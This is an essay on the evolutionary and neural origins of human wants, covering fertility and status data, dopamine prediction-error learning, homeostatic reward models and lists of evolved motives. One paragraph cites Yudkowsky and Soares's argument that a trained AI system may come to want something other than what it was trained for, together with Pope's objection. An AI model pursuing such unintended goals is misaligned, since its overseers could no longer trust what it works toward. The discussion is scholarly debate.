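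Some of their best evidence concerns status. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. The studies measured men's status by their strength or size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and their reproductive success by outcomes such as wives, births and surviving children. Higher-status men tended to do better, with an overall correlation of 0.19. The correlation was about 0.18 for both foragers and farmers with ploughs, so the link doesn't seem to depend on inherited land or kings with harems.

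The link is weak, though. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation between men. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found a correlation of 0.80 between rank and mating success in other male primates, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the human one mixes mating success with other outcomes. A small advantage can still matter if it lasts for thousands of generations. Among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that men who could win fights and men who had earned respect both had more children within marriage, and that fewer of the respected men's children died.

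People in nonindustrial societies may also do better by having fewer babies than they can. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, says that a "Darwinian demon" breeding at the maximum rate would fail in the real world. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used parish registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They found evidence of a trade-off between the number of children a woman had and those children's survival and reproduction.

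Both sides can accept all of this. If selection gave people a desire for status because status used to bring children, then high-status men should have more children wherever conditions are still roughly like the old ones. A fitness-maximiser would behave the same way there. Population growth doesn't settle the question either. Tooby and Cosmides grant that the population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, but they credit this apparent success mostly to better food production and medicine. The growth could have happened even if many other human tendencies had stopped serving fitness altogether.

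Researchers can tell the two views apart only where the things people want no longer lead to more descendants. Industrial societies are the natural place to look, but behavioural ecologists studied them relatively little, according to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, partly because low birth rates led them to assume that people there were unlikely to be maximising fitness.

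### Falling birth rates

Birth rates are still falling in many rich countries. Demographers usually report the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if the current year's birth rates held throughout her life. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. In 2025 the rate was 1.32 in Germany, the lowest since 1997, according to Statistisches Bundesamt's *Zusammengefasste Geburtenziffer sinkt im Jahr 2025 auf 1,32 Kinder je Frau*. Canada's was 1.26, level with its record low, as Alberga (2026) reported in *StatCan says fertility rate remains at the all-time low*. Japan's fell for the tenth year running to 1.14, according to Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*.

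South Korea's fertility rate rose only from 0.75 to 0.8, according to Yonhap's *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (Mann, 2026) reports that the US birth rate was the lowest ever recorded, even though women over 30 were having more babies. While women are putting off having children, the annual rate is a little lower than the number they will eventually have. The average Canadian mother is now 31.9 when she gives birth, compared with 26.7 in 1976.

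Tooby and Cosmides observe that prosperous people have fewer children than they could, and fewer than many poorer families around them, which would be strange if humans were fitness-maximisers. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged more than ten children per family for years, but other people did not rush to copy their methods. Tooby and Cosmides suspect that people would be more interested in an actress's neckline than in how the Hutterites had so many children.

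### Why have families become smaller?

The simplest explanation for the fall in births is contraception. On this view, people evolved to want sex and status, and in the past sex led to children. Births fell once people could have sex without having children. Many evolutionary psychologists accept this account, but Colleran finds almost no theoretical work that develops it. It also doesn't explain why a couple would prefer a small family. Contraceptives make one possible, but people who wanted eight children would choose not to use them.

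A second explanation is that parents invest more in fewer children. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that in economies that reward skill, each extra year of education raises what a child can earn, so parents can keep spending usefully on one child almost without limit. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds that children no longer help produce the family's food, relatives live too far away to help, and fewer children die from causes parents can't control. Parents can therefore be more confident that their investment in a child won't be wasted.

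Adults may also have few children because they are competing for status themselves. Long training and demanding careers take up the years in which people could have children, so those who reach the top have often had few. If others imitate those they admire, or do what most people around them do, small families can then spread to people who gain nothing from them. Relatives may once have slowed this spread by nagging younger people to have babies, but people now spend more of their time with friends and colleagues, who are less likely to nag them.

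Paul Turke and Patricia Draper suggested that a prosperous woman who lives far from her family may feel poor, because the mechanism that assesses whether she has the resources to raise a child responds to the number of relatives nearby and only weakly to her wealth. Tooby and Cosmides call this idea promising. If it is right, money alone may do little to raise birth rates.

These explanations are compatible. Colleran suggests treating the origin, spread and persistence of small families as separate problems, since what led the first couples to have two children may differ from what leads their great-grandchildren to do the same.

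### Do small families pay off later?

Low birth rates could still increase fitness in the long run. A couple with two children might give them enough education and money to end up with more great-grandchildren than a couple with five. Testing this requires records spanning several generations.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, had such records for Sweden. They followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, along with all their registered descendants up to the end of 2009. They also knew how many children these people's parents had and what work the head of the household did. To combine generations into one measure, they estimated each person's fitness as follows:

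estimated fitness = sum over living descendants of (relatedness × expected number of further children)

Relatedness is 0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild and 0.125 for a great-grandchild. A granddaughter who can expect 1.2 more children therefore adds 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3. A daughter past childbearing age adds nothing herself, but her children count separately.

People from small families did get better school marks and have higher incomes. Those from families of seven or more children had marks 0.33 standard deviations lower and incomes 0.21 standard deviations lower than those from families of one or two, after adjusting for their parents' social position and other differences. The advantages of a small family were larger among the better-off and persisted, though more weakly, among the original parents' great-grandchildren.

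Coming from a small family didn't give later generations better survival, more marriages or more children. People in the cohort who had more children also had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and the relationship was nearly linear, even for the largest families. The correlation between the number of children a person had and estimated fitness was 0.84.

The Swedish data also weaken the case that the pill made families smaller. The cohort's parents averaged 3.2 children. Cohort members who had children averaged 2.3, and most would have started their families before the pill went on sale around 1960.

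There are reasons not to rely too heavily on one study. Sweden's unusually generous welfare state may protect the children of large families from the worst effects of having to share. Couples who have five children may also be healthier or more religious than couples who have one, and may pass these traits on, so the straight line doesn't show what would have happened if a particular couple had had another baby. And having few children could still prove an advantage after 2009. Some theorists have suggested that wealthy families with few children survive the rare disasters that wipe out others. But Colleran reports that researchers who modelled such a scenario found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which small families did better. She knew of no evidence that low fertility leads to more descendants.

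*The long-lasting legacy of reproduction* covers a much longer period, using a genealogical archive to estimate people's genetic contribution about ten generations later. It finds that the number of children they had still affected that contribution. Ten generations take 250 years or more, so the earliest people studied lived before most of the fall in birth rates. Data on their families therefore can't show whether having fewer children today increases a person's long-term genetic contribution.

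The Swedish results best fit Kaplan's version of the investment theory. He thinks parents strive for wealth and status, for themselves and their children, because these once led to more descendants, and that they keep striving even though this no longer happens. Goodman and colleagues take their findings to support the view that parents limit their families in order to give their children these advantages, which goes further than the findings themselves. Better school marks may result from having a small family without being anyone's motive for it, and couples who stopped at two because all their friends did would produce the same figures.

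### Wanting fitness and being shaped by it

Falling birth rates are good evidence that almost nobody wants reproductive fitness, but they don't support the conclusion that selection for fitness played no part in shaping what people want. People sometimes confuse these two conclusions.

Many people want children, some more than anything else, but wanting a child is different from wanting fitness. Two nieces together carry, on average, as many copies of a person's genes as one daughter, yet very few people who long for a daughter would be satisfied if their sister had twins. Others adopt an unrelated child and love it just as much. They want a child to bring up, whether or not it shares their genes.

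People's wants misfire in ways that suggest selection shaped them. People like saccharin because sweetness used to come with food, and couples who use contraception still want sex. The kibbutz children avoided exactly the people that an evolved sexual aversion to siblings would have led them to avoid. For this reason, Tooby and Cosmides consider maladaptive behaviour as informative as adaptive behaviour. But these are favourable cases, and showing that another want evolved, and what it evolved for, requires separate evidence.

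Selection hasn't stopped. If a wish for a large family is partly heritable, the straight line in the Swedish data suggests that it should slowly become more common, and people in the distant future might want children much more than we do. Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data to test this. Ways of life may also change too quickly for selection to catch up, which is one explanation Colleran lists for persistently low birth rates.

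In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI system to produce certain results may leave it wanting something else, much as selection for fitness left people wanting ice cream. Quintin Pope had already answered an earlier version of this argument in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Pope argues that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through their reward signals and the way they learn, whereas AI training adjusts the system itself. If so, the values people learn from their own reward signals are a better guide to what an AI will want than evolution's failure to make fitness their goal.

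## How does an evolved drive turn into wanting something?

People are born with hunger, but not with a desire for cheese sandwiches. To develop a desire like that, a person has to learn which things meet the body's needs, and those things have to become attractive when the body needs them. Most of what researchers know about this process comes from rats, mice and monkeys, because they can control what these animals eat and record their brain activity.

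### Hull's theory and its failures

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that rewards work by reducing drives. By "drive" he meant the push that a bodily need creates. An unfed rat is restless, eating relieves it, and the relief makes the rat more likely to repeat whatever it did just before. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes this as the dominant theory of motivation in the psychology of the 1940s and 1950s. If it were right, human goals would be fairly easy to trace to evolved drives, because every goal would be something that had once met a bodily need or led to something that did.

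But animals also work for things that meet no need. Rats will work for saccharin, which gives them no energy. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and found that the rats would press a bar to switch on the current. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reports that rats often choose this stimulation over food and sex. At about the same time as Olds and Milner, Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles, which they learned to take apart without a food reward.

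Hull's theory also fails because meeting a need isn't always rewarding. Animals won't work for food that goes straight into a vein. Keramati and Gutkin describe a 1969 experiment with thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow one appeared. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and the animals soon switched to it. For the other group, it sent the same amount of water into the stomach through a tube, and the animals showed no interest in the key. Yet the water in the stomach did relieve their thirst. When the experimenter mixed the two routes, the animals stopped pecking after a certain total amount, regardless of how much came by each route. It seems that the sensation of drinking made pecking worthwhile, and that the animals stopped when their bodies had enough water.

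Harlow answered the puzzle he had raised by proposing that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things. They may have one, but a theory that adds a new drive whenever an animal does something unexpected explains very little, because no behavior could prove it wrong.

### Learning from prediction errors

Later theories focused on how an animal comes to expect a reward, rather than on what the reward does for its body. If a light always comes before food, a rat learns to expect food when it sees the light. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, even though food follows it every time. The rat already expects food when it sees the light, so the food doesn't bring the surprise it needs to learn about the sound.

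The usual formula for this surprise is:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

A state is the situation the animal is in, such as "the bell has just rung". V(state) is the total future reward the animal expects from there, and V(next state) is what it expects one step later. The reward it receives during the step is r. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward prediction error, δ (delta), is positive when things turn out better than the animal expected and negative when they turn out worse. The animal then corrects V(state) by adding a fraction of δ to it.

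Suppose a dog hears a bell and gets food worth 10 one step later. Let γ be 0.9, and let the dog correct its expectation by half of each error. The bell rings at unpredictable times, so the moments before it keep a value of about zero. At first the bell means nothing to the dog, and the food comes as a complete surprise:

| Pairing | Error when the bell rings | Error when the food comes | Value of the bell afterwards |
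|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 9.4 |
| After many | 9 | 0 | 10 |

By the end, the bell pleasantly surprises the dog, but the food no longer does. If the food then doesn't come, the error at that moment is 0 − 10 = −10.

Schultz and colleagues noticed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the numbers in such a table. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired below their normal rate at the moment the juice should have arrived.

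This fills a large gap in Hull's theory. A banknote doesn't reduce hunger, but it can gain value from the food it predicts, just as the bell did. This also makes the electrodes less mysterious, because the pathways linked to dopamine neurons are among the best places to put them, and the current may produce something like a prediction error without any reward. But the formula takes the reward, r, as given, so it explains how the bell gains value from the food but not why the food has value in the first place.

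### What does dopamine signal?

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls the dopamine hypothesis one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, "although not without controversy". The controversy has grown recently.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. Mice that waited one minute between trials needed an average of 94 trials before they began licking at the tone, while mice that waited ten minutes needed 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Both groups needed about the same total training time, so the first group apparently learned nothing extra from nine-tenths of its trials. The ratio of trials needed was nearly the same when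 the waits were 30 and 300 seconds.

In the dog example, each pairing corrects half the error, however long the dog has waited since the last one. The numbers would fit if that fraction grew in proportion to the wait, but nothing in the theory implies that it should. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which the animal learns backwards, working out after a reward arrives what tends to come before it. In this model, dopamine helps to mark the likely cause.

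Defenders of prediction also have evidence. Qian and colleagues gave animals extra rewards, which weakened the link between an established cue and its reward. The link weakened less when another cue came before the extra rewards, and the researchers took this to mean that the animals were predicting forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls that conclusion premature, because the animals may have treated the two cues as interchangeable. If so, each extra reward that followed the other cue would have helped preserve the old link.

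Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers record dopamine in different brain regions. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) measured it in several regions at once. In the striatum, a deep brain region important for reward and action, dopamine mostly followed prediction error. In the medial prefrontal cortex and part of the amygdala, it depended more on how intense the stimulus was. *The phantastic organ* defends the further possibility that dopamine reflects how confident an animal can be in its current plan. An unexpected reward would usually raise that confidence, so this account is often hard to distinguish from the prediction error account.

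The origin of human goals doesn't depend much on whether the forward or the backward account is right. On both accounts, a neutral thing can become attractive because it occurs together with something that was already attractive.

### Wanting without liking

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that dopamine makes rewards, and the cues for them, attractive and hard to ignore, but doesn't produce the pleasure of having them. They call the attraction "wanting", or incentive salience, and the pleasure "liking". Rats show whether they like a taste by sticking out their tongues and licking their paws for sugar, and by gaping and shaking their heads at something bitter. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still reacted to sugar as if they enjoyed it.

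In a later paper, *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson describe the brain systems behind "wanting" as large and robust, and those behind "liking" as small and fragile. They explain addiction as "wanting" that has become excessive, so an addict can crave a drug intensely while getting little pleasure from it.

This kind of wanting is also different from having a goal. The runner who passes the bakery may feel drawn to the door by the smell of bread while planning to go straight home. If she buys a croissant, she will probably say she did it because she enjoys croissants. She may well enjoy them, but her enjoyment and her attraction to the smell have partly separate causes, so one could be strong while the other was weak.

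### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether an animal could suddenly want something that it had only ever found disgusting. They used a salt solution three times as concentrated as seawater. Rats won't normally drink anything so salty, so the researchers squirted it into their mouths through a small tube. The experiment went as follows:

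1. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and a squirt of salt followed. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar. A third lever came before nothing.
2. Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.
3. One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. None of the rats had been in this state before, because laboratory food contains plenty of salt.
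4. The next day the researchers presented the levers again, without any salt or sugar.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Over 80% of them also made some of the movements that rats make when they like a taste. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so the injections hadn't simply made them more excitable. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less.

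This is very hard to explain if a cue's value is only a record of past rewards. Suppose the squirt of salt was worth −10 to a healthy rat, and the lever had come to be worth −10 too. In the depleted rat, the same squirt might be worth +10. With the dog's learning rule, the first new taste would produce an error of 20 and raise the lever's value to 0, and a second would raise it to 5. The rat should therefore keep avoiding the lever until it has tasted the salt again at least once or twice, but the real rats stopped avoiding it before they had tasted the salt in their depleted state.

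*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) suggests that the rats remembered the salty taste the lever led to, and not just how bad it had been. When the lever appeared, their brains could work out afresh what that taste was worth in their present condition. Dayan had also co-written the 1997 paper on dopamine. Memory alone couldn't have made salt attractive, since all the rats' memories of intense saltiness were unpleasant. They had also had no chance to learn to connect a lack of sodium with the attraction of salt, so by far the most likely explanation is that the connection is inborn.

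Robinson and Berridge express the change with a formula that multiplies or shrinks nothing in the rat's memory. It adds a term for the state of the body:

value now = (r + log κ) + γV(next state)

Here r is the value the rat learned, and κ (kappa) stands for its current bodily state. In a healthy rat κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value doesn't change. If r is −10 and a lack of sodium raises log κ to 15, the lever becomes worth 5, ignoring any later rewards. The formula describes the reversal, but it doesn't explain why κ rises for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever, which still depends on the inborn connection.

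The experiment had only 12 rats, and other animals have failed similar tests. In earlier studies, rats that had learned an action for getting salt didn't perform it when they first lacked sodium. They had to taste the salt while short of sodium before they would work for it. Cues can also keep attracting animals after the food they signal has lost its value, especially after long training. Dopamine's role isn't settled either. Robinson and Berridge found strong activity in dopamine-related regions when depleted rats saw the salt lever, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in one of those regions, the nucleus accumbens, didn't affect salt appetite.

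Still, a single clear case is enough to refute the claim that *all* wanting comes from past enjoyment. This case is also a very good example of an evolved drive producing a new want. Wild animals sometimes run short of sodium, and those that could remember where they had once found an unpleasantly salty rock would have had an advantage. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of Kenyan elephants following the smell of volcanic smoke back to a mountain where they had chewed salty rocks.

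### Measuring the distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin set out to repair Hull's theory by combining it with the mathematics of prediction error. The body keeps temperature, blood sugar, water and other variables close to certain levels, known as set points. They measure how far the body is from all of them at once:

D = (sum over all variables of |set point − present level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how quickly large gaps come to matter more than small ones. The reward from an outcome is then the amount by which it reduces this distance:

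r = D before − D after

If n = 4 and m = 2, a woman who is 5 units short of energy and has enough of everything else has a D of 25. A snack worth 4 units leaves her 1 unit short and lowers D to 1, so its reward is 24. If she had been 10 units short, the same snack would have had a reward of 100 − 36 = 64, because food is more rewarding when she is hungrier. If she had been only 1 unit short, the snack would have taken her 3 units past the set point, and its reward would have been −8. If she is 5 units short of energy and also 10 units short of water, her thirst reduces the snack's reward from 24 to about 3. Keramati and Gutkin use the same effect to explain why people don't play chess on an empty stomach.

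They also prove that seeking this kind of reward is the same thing as looking after the body. For an animal that ends up at its set points:

total discounted reward = D at the start − (1 − γ) × total discounted distance

The animal can't change where it starts, so the only way to collect more reward is to spend less time far from its set points. If γ were 1, the last term would vanish, and it would make no difference whether the animal ate promptly or nearly starved first. Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason animals should care more about rewards that come sooner.

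The theory explains several cases that Hull's could not. In one experiment, researchers gave animals the same cue each day before injecting them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up at the cue, before there was any drop to correct. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, warming up early is worthwhile because it prevents a larger deviation from normal temperature later.

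To account for saccharin, they assume that the brain estimates food's effect on the body from its taste and smell, so it treats saccharin as if it had calories. It doesn't count food delivered into a vein, because that food has no taste. Animals can also learn to make better estimates. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* described a newly identified pathway that helps to connect flavours with nutrients, in which specialised neurons trigger dopamine release in the left amygdala.

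Overeating is harder to explain. To account for why people keep eating very tasty food when they are full, Keramati and Gutkin add an extra amount, T, to the reward that doesn't depend on any set point. This fits the facts, but it brings back a problem the theory was supposed to remove, because part of the reward is now unexplained. They also say they can't yet account for rewards without a set point, such as company or novelty, so Harlow's monkeys remain unexplained too.

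### Which rewards would selection favour?

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated animals that learn by prediction error, gave them different reward signals, and looked for the signals that led to the highest fitness.

In their first simulation, an animal lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one life to the next. Eating stopped the animal being hungry for one step and added one point to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning rewards to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let animals learn under each for 75,000 steps. The best was:

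| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

An obvious reward signal would copy fitness, giving one reward for having eaten and another for everything else. Many signals did better than the best signal of this kind, and all of them made thirst unpleasant for a hungry animal. The best penalty for thirst was 0.04, the difference between the first two rows. If the penalty was too large, avoiding thirst became so rewarding that animals didn't eat often enough.

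Tooby and Cosmides argued that evolution did not produce a desire for fitness partly because effects on fitness appear slowly. In this simulation, a meal increased fitness immediately, but rewarding something else still helped. An animal that cares only about eating has to learn in each lifetime that drinking makes eating possible, whereas one that dislikes thirst is motivated to drink from birth and only has to learn where the water is.

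The second simulation comes closer to Harlow's monkeys. The grid now had two boxes, and an animal could get food only by opening a closed box and eating immediately, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Singh and colleagues searched about 54,000 reward signals, and the best one made opening a box slightly rewarding to a hungry animal, whether or not there was food inside. Animals with this reward signal spent the first half of their lives opening boxes for no benefit. When the food arrived, they had already learned to open boxes, while animals whose rewards copied fitness had only just begun to learn.

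A monkey that enjoys taking a puzzle apart may be like the simulated animal with the empty boxes. If monkeys that fiddled with things tended to find more to eat, selection could have made fiddling rewarding in itself. But the simulation shows only that such a reward could be useful. Singh and colleagues tried every reward signal on a list they had drawn up themselves, which included signals based on the state of the boxes. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) uses a more natural procedure, in which simulated animals pass on slightly altered reward signals to their young and die of hunger or old age, so no experimenter has to choose which signals survive. Showing which rewards humans actually inherited would take a different kind of evidence.

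### From thirst to a career

These theories work best for thirst, hunger and pain. A woman who is short of water becomes thirsty without deciding to. Water becomes more attractive to her, she goes to the tap because she has learned that water comes out of it, and she stops drinking when she has had enough. Researchers can test each step by changing how much water an animal has or how it gets the water. Pain is unpleasant without any learning, and learning from pain seems to follow similar rules to learning from food. When Burke and colleagues spaced electric shocks three times as far apart, mice learned to freeze at the warning cue after a third as many shocks.

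It is much less clear how drives like these lead to a career. Suppose a student wants to become a surgeon, which takes ten years. There is no set point for being a surgeon. A surgeon's salary could gain value from the food and warmth it buys, but discounting makes this a weak explanation. If a reward lost just 1% of its value for every day of waiting, a reward ten years away would be worth less than a trillionth of its full value today, which is too little to motivate her to study.

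She probably has nearer rewards as well, such as her teachers' approval or her interest in the work, and she may come to want the career for its own sake. She can also picture herself as a surgeon and plan for it, which a rat can't do. But Keramati and Gutkin leave rewards like approval and interest for future work. Nobody has yet measured how much of their appeal is inborn, or traced the steps from a drive to the choice of surgery over law.

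Someone on hunger strike for a political cause is a still harder case. Her body is far from its set point, so the theories correctly predict that food will become more and more attractive to her, but they don't explain why she refuses it. Assigning the cause a reward large enough to outweigh the food would be no better an explanation than Harlow's drive to manipulate things, unless there were independent evidence for the size of that reward.

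## Can human aims be reduced to a list of evolved motives?

The student who wants to become a surgeon would be easier to explain if people were born wanting not just food, water and warmth, but also to win respect, look after others and understand things. Surgery could then appeal to several of these motives at once. Psychologists have been listing such motives for more than a century. They usually use "motive" to mean a lasting tendency to seek a certain kind of thing, not the desire that moved someone on a particular day.

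### Four lists

In *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), William McDougall paired seven main instincts with emotions, such as flight with fear and pugnacity with anger. He tested whether an instinct was basic by checking whether other higher animals showed a similar impulse and emotion, and whether some people with mental illness showed them in an exaggerated form. He added several instincts without such a clear emotion, including the instincts to acquire and build things.

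In 1943, Abraham Maslow proposed five needs, based mostly on clinical experience: bodily needs, safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation, which means becoming everything one is capable of becoming. He ordered them by urgency, so a starving man looks for food before he worries about respect. Maslow nevertheless objected to cataloguing drives, writing that "lists of drives will get us nowhere".

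In 2010 Douglas Kenrick and colleagues rebuilt Maslow's hierarchy around survival and reproduction. They replaced self-actualisation at the top with finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting, arguing that the urge to paint or compose may well serve status and courtship. Robert Aunger and Valerie Curtis started from the tasks that human ancestors had to perform to survive and reproduce, and asked which ones required a separate motive. They arrived at 15 motives, including disgust, hoarding, justice and play.

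| List | Starting point | Number of motives | Closest to status |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall | Emotions and impulses shared with other animals | 7 main instincts, plus others | Self-assertion |
| Maslow | Clinical experience | 5 | Esteem |
| Kenrick and colleagues | Evolutionary function, and when each motive appears in life | 7 | Status |
| Aunger and Curtis | Ancestral tasks | 15 | Status |

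The lists differ in length, but each covers safety, company and social status. Of the four, only McDougall's and Aunger and Curtis's have a heading for curiosity.

Much of the disagreement is about how finely to divide motives. Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, count McDougall among their forerunners, but they want a far more detailed list. They think selection gave people inborn concepts such as "snake", "free-rider" and "my child", and "perhaps thousands of others". A list based on ancestral problems can be almost any length, because staying alive can be counted as a single problem or split into smaller ones, such as avoiding snakes, infections and angry neighbours.

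### A survey in 42 countries

*Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 15,915 adults about a revised version of Kenrick's seven motives. The revised list left out bodily needs, added avoiding disease, and widened parenting to the care of relatives in general. Kenrick worked on the survey, which questioned 8,998 people in 32 countries between 2016 and 2019, and another 6,917 in 29 countries during the first year of the pandemic.

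Participants rated 66 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), six for each of 11 scales. One of the statements about status was "It's important to me that others respect my rank or position." People without a partner or children skipped the questions about them. These are the results for seven of the scales, with the lowest and highest national averages from either period:

| Scale | Average, 2016–19 | Average, 2020 | Lowest country | Highest country |
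|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a partner | 5.69 | 5.73 | 4.53 (Saudi Arabia) | 6.25 (Spain) |
| Caring for family | 5.66 | 5.70 | 4.84 (Sweden) | 6.43 (Senegal) |
| Belonging to groups | 4.98 | 5.05 | 4.43 (United States) | 5.65 (Italy) |
| Status | 4.60 | 4.56 | 3.70 (United States) | 5.81 (Senegal) |
| Self-protection | 4.59 | 4.79 | 3.59 (Germany) | 5.57 (Nigeria) |
| Avoiding disease | 4.02 | 4.61 | 3.19 (Germany) | 5.34 (Nigeria) |
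| Finding a partner | 3.41 | 3.23 | 2.46 (United Kingdom) | 4.18 (Japan) |

In every country and both periods, people scored higher on caring for family than on finding a partner. Some of this difference probably comes from the wording of the questions rather than from people's motives. It is easier to agree that "Caring for family members is important to me" than that "I spend a lot of time thinking about ways to meet possible dating partners". People who already had partners also answered the questions about finding one.

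Other scores varied greatly by country and over time. The average for avoiding disease rose from 3.55 to 5.07 in Brazil and from 4.05 to 5.13 in the United States, but hardly changed in China. The pandemic is the obvious explanation, though the second round surveyed different people, who were about four years older on average. When Pick and colleagues grouped countries by their overall profiles from before the pandemic, the United States was grouped with several Latin American countries, and South Korea was close to Canada.

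Most participants were people the researchers could easily reach, such as students and paid online workers. They could only rate the motives on the list, so the survey couldn't reveal any that the list had missed. Pick and colleagues published the results as data for others to use and did not test whether the seven motives are universal.

### What does a list explain?

The runner's reasons are easy to fit to the list. Wanting to stay healthy could come under avoiding disease, and wanting to see her daughter grow up comes under caring for family. If she really goes out for the quiet half hour, the survey has a scale for wanting time alone. But Aunger and Curtis's list also includes comfort, which could have accounted for her staying in bed, so the list hasn't yet explained why she runs.

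Defenders of the lists can point to predictions. Pick and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers prompted people to think about danger or romance, then saw changes in what those people noticed, how readily they conformed and how they handled money. In some, men took more risks after thinking about romance. But David Shanks and colleagues didn't find the effects when they tried in 2015 to repeat experiments on how romantic thoughts affect spending and risk-taking.

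In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2025) make the more basic argument that naming a motive doesn't explain what produces a behaviour, even when the motive predicts it well. Their main example is the need for competence, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan proposed in 1985 as a basic human need to experience mastery and success. Psychologists use it to explain why Harlow's monkeys took puzzles apart, why people explore when they have nothing obvious to gain, and why some people study a subject for years.

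Murayama and Jach don't think this explanation is circular. Someone who had only watched monkeys with puzzles could use it to predict that they would also explore a new room, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. But the need is a black box, because the explanation leaves out what happens inside the monkey that leads it to pick up the puzzle.

This causes practical problems too. Suppose researchers want to know whether feeling competent improves pupils' maths results. They should adjust for self-esteem if it is a separate influence on the results, but if it is part of feeling competent, adjusting for it removes some of the effect they want to measure. They can't tell from the definition of the need whether to adjust.

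### A learner with no need for competence

Murayama and Jach suggest replacing the black box with a description of the steps that produce the behaviour. For the need for competence, they offer this one:

1. A learner notices a gap in what it knows.
2. It estimates how rewarding the missing information would be.
3. If the estimate is high enough, it looks for the information.
4. Finding the information is rewarding, which makes the learner value similar information more.
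5. The new knowledge reveals further gaps, and the process starts again.

A learner like this would explore and keep learning as if it had a need for competence, although no part of it represents mastery or success. Murayama and Jach think the same is true of many broad motives. People notice a pattern in what they do and feel, call it something like a "need for competence", and then mistake the pattern for its cause.

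The steps also give different causes for a burst of exploration and for years of study, which the single need explains in the same way. The burst comes from the value of the missing information, while the years of study come from the loop in step 5. Researchers could therefore look for people who have one without the other, such as someone who gets curious about many subjects but loses interest in each within an afternoon.

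In one of the commentaries published with the article, Nathalie André and Roy Baumeister asked what makes a reward rewarding. They think people want food, sex and status because wanting these things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. They argued that people don't always want to fill gaps in their knowledge, since people know that they don't know the phone numbers of distant strangers and have no wish to find out. They also wrote that couples don't have sex to fill gaps in their knowledge, except perhaps the first time.

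I find this objection largely convincing. Murayama and Jach admit that their model doesn't specify which information is rewarding, and they reply that evolution shaped us to find certain things rewarding. So their model still needs inborn rewards, just as the formula for prediction error needed a value for the food. But they deny that those rewards have to be as broad as "competence" or "belonging". A child might be born liking surprises, and the rest could follow from learning.

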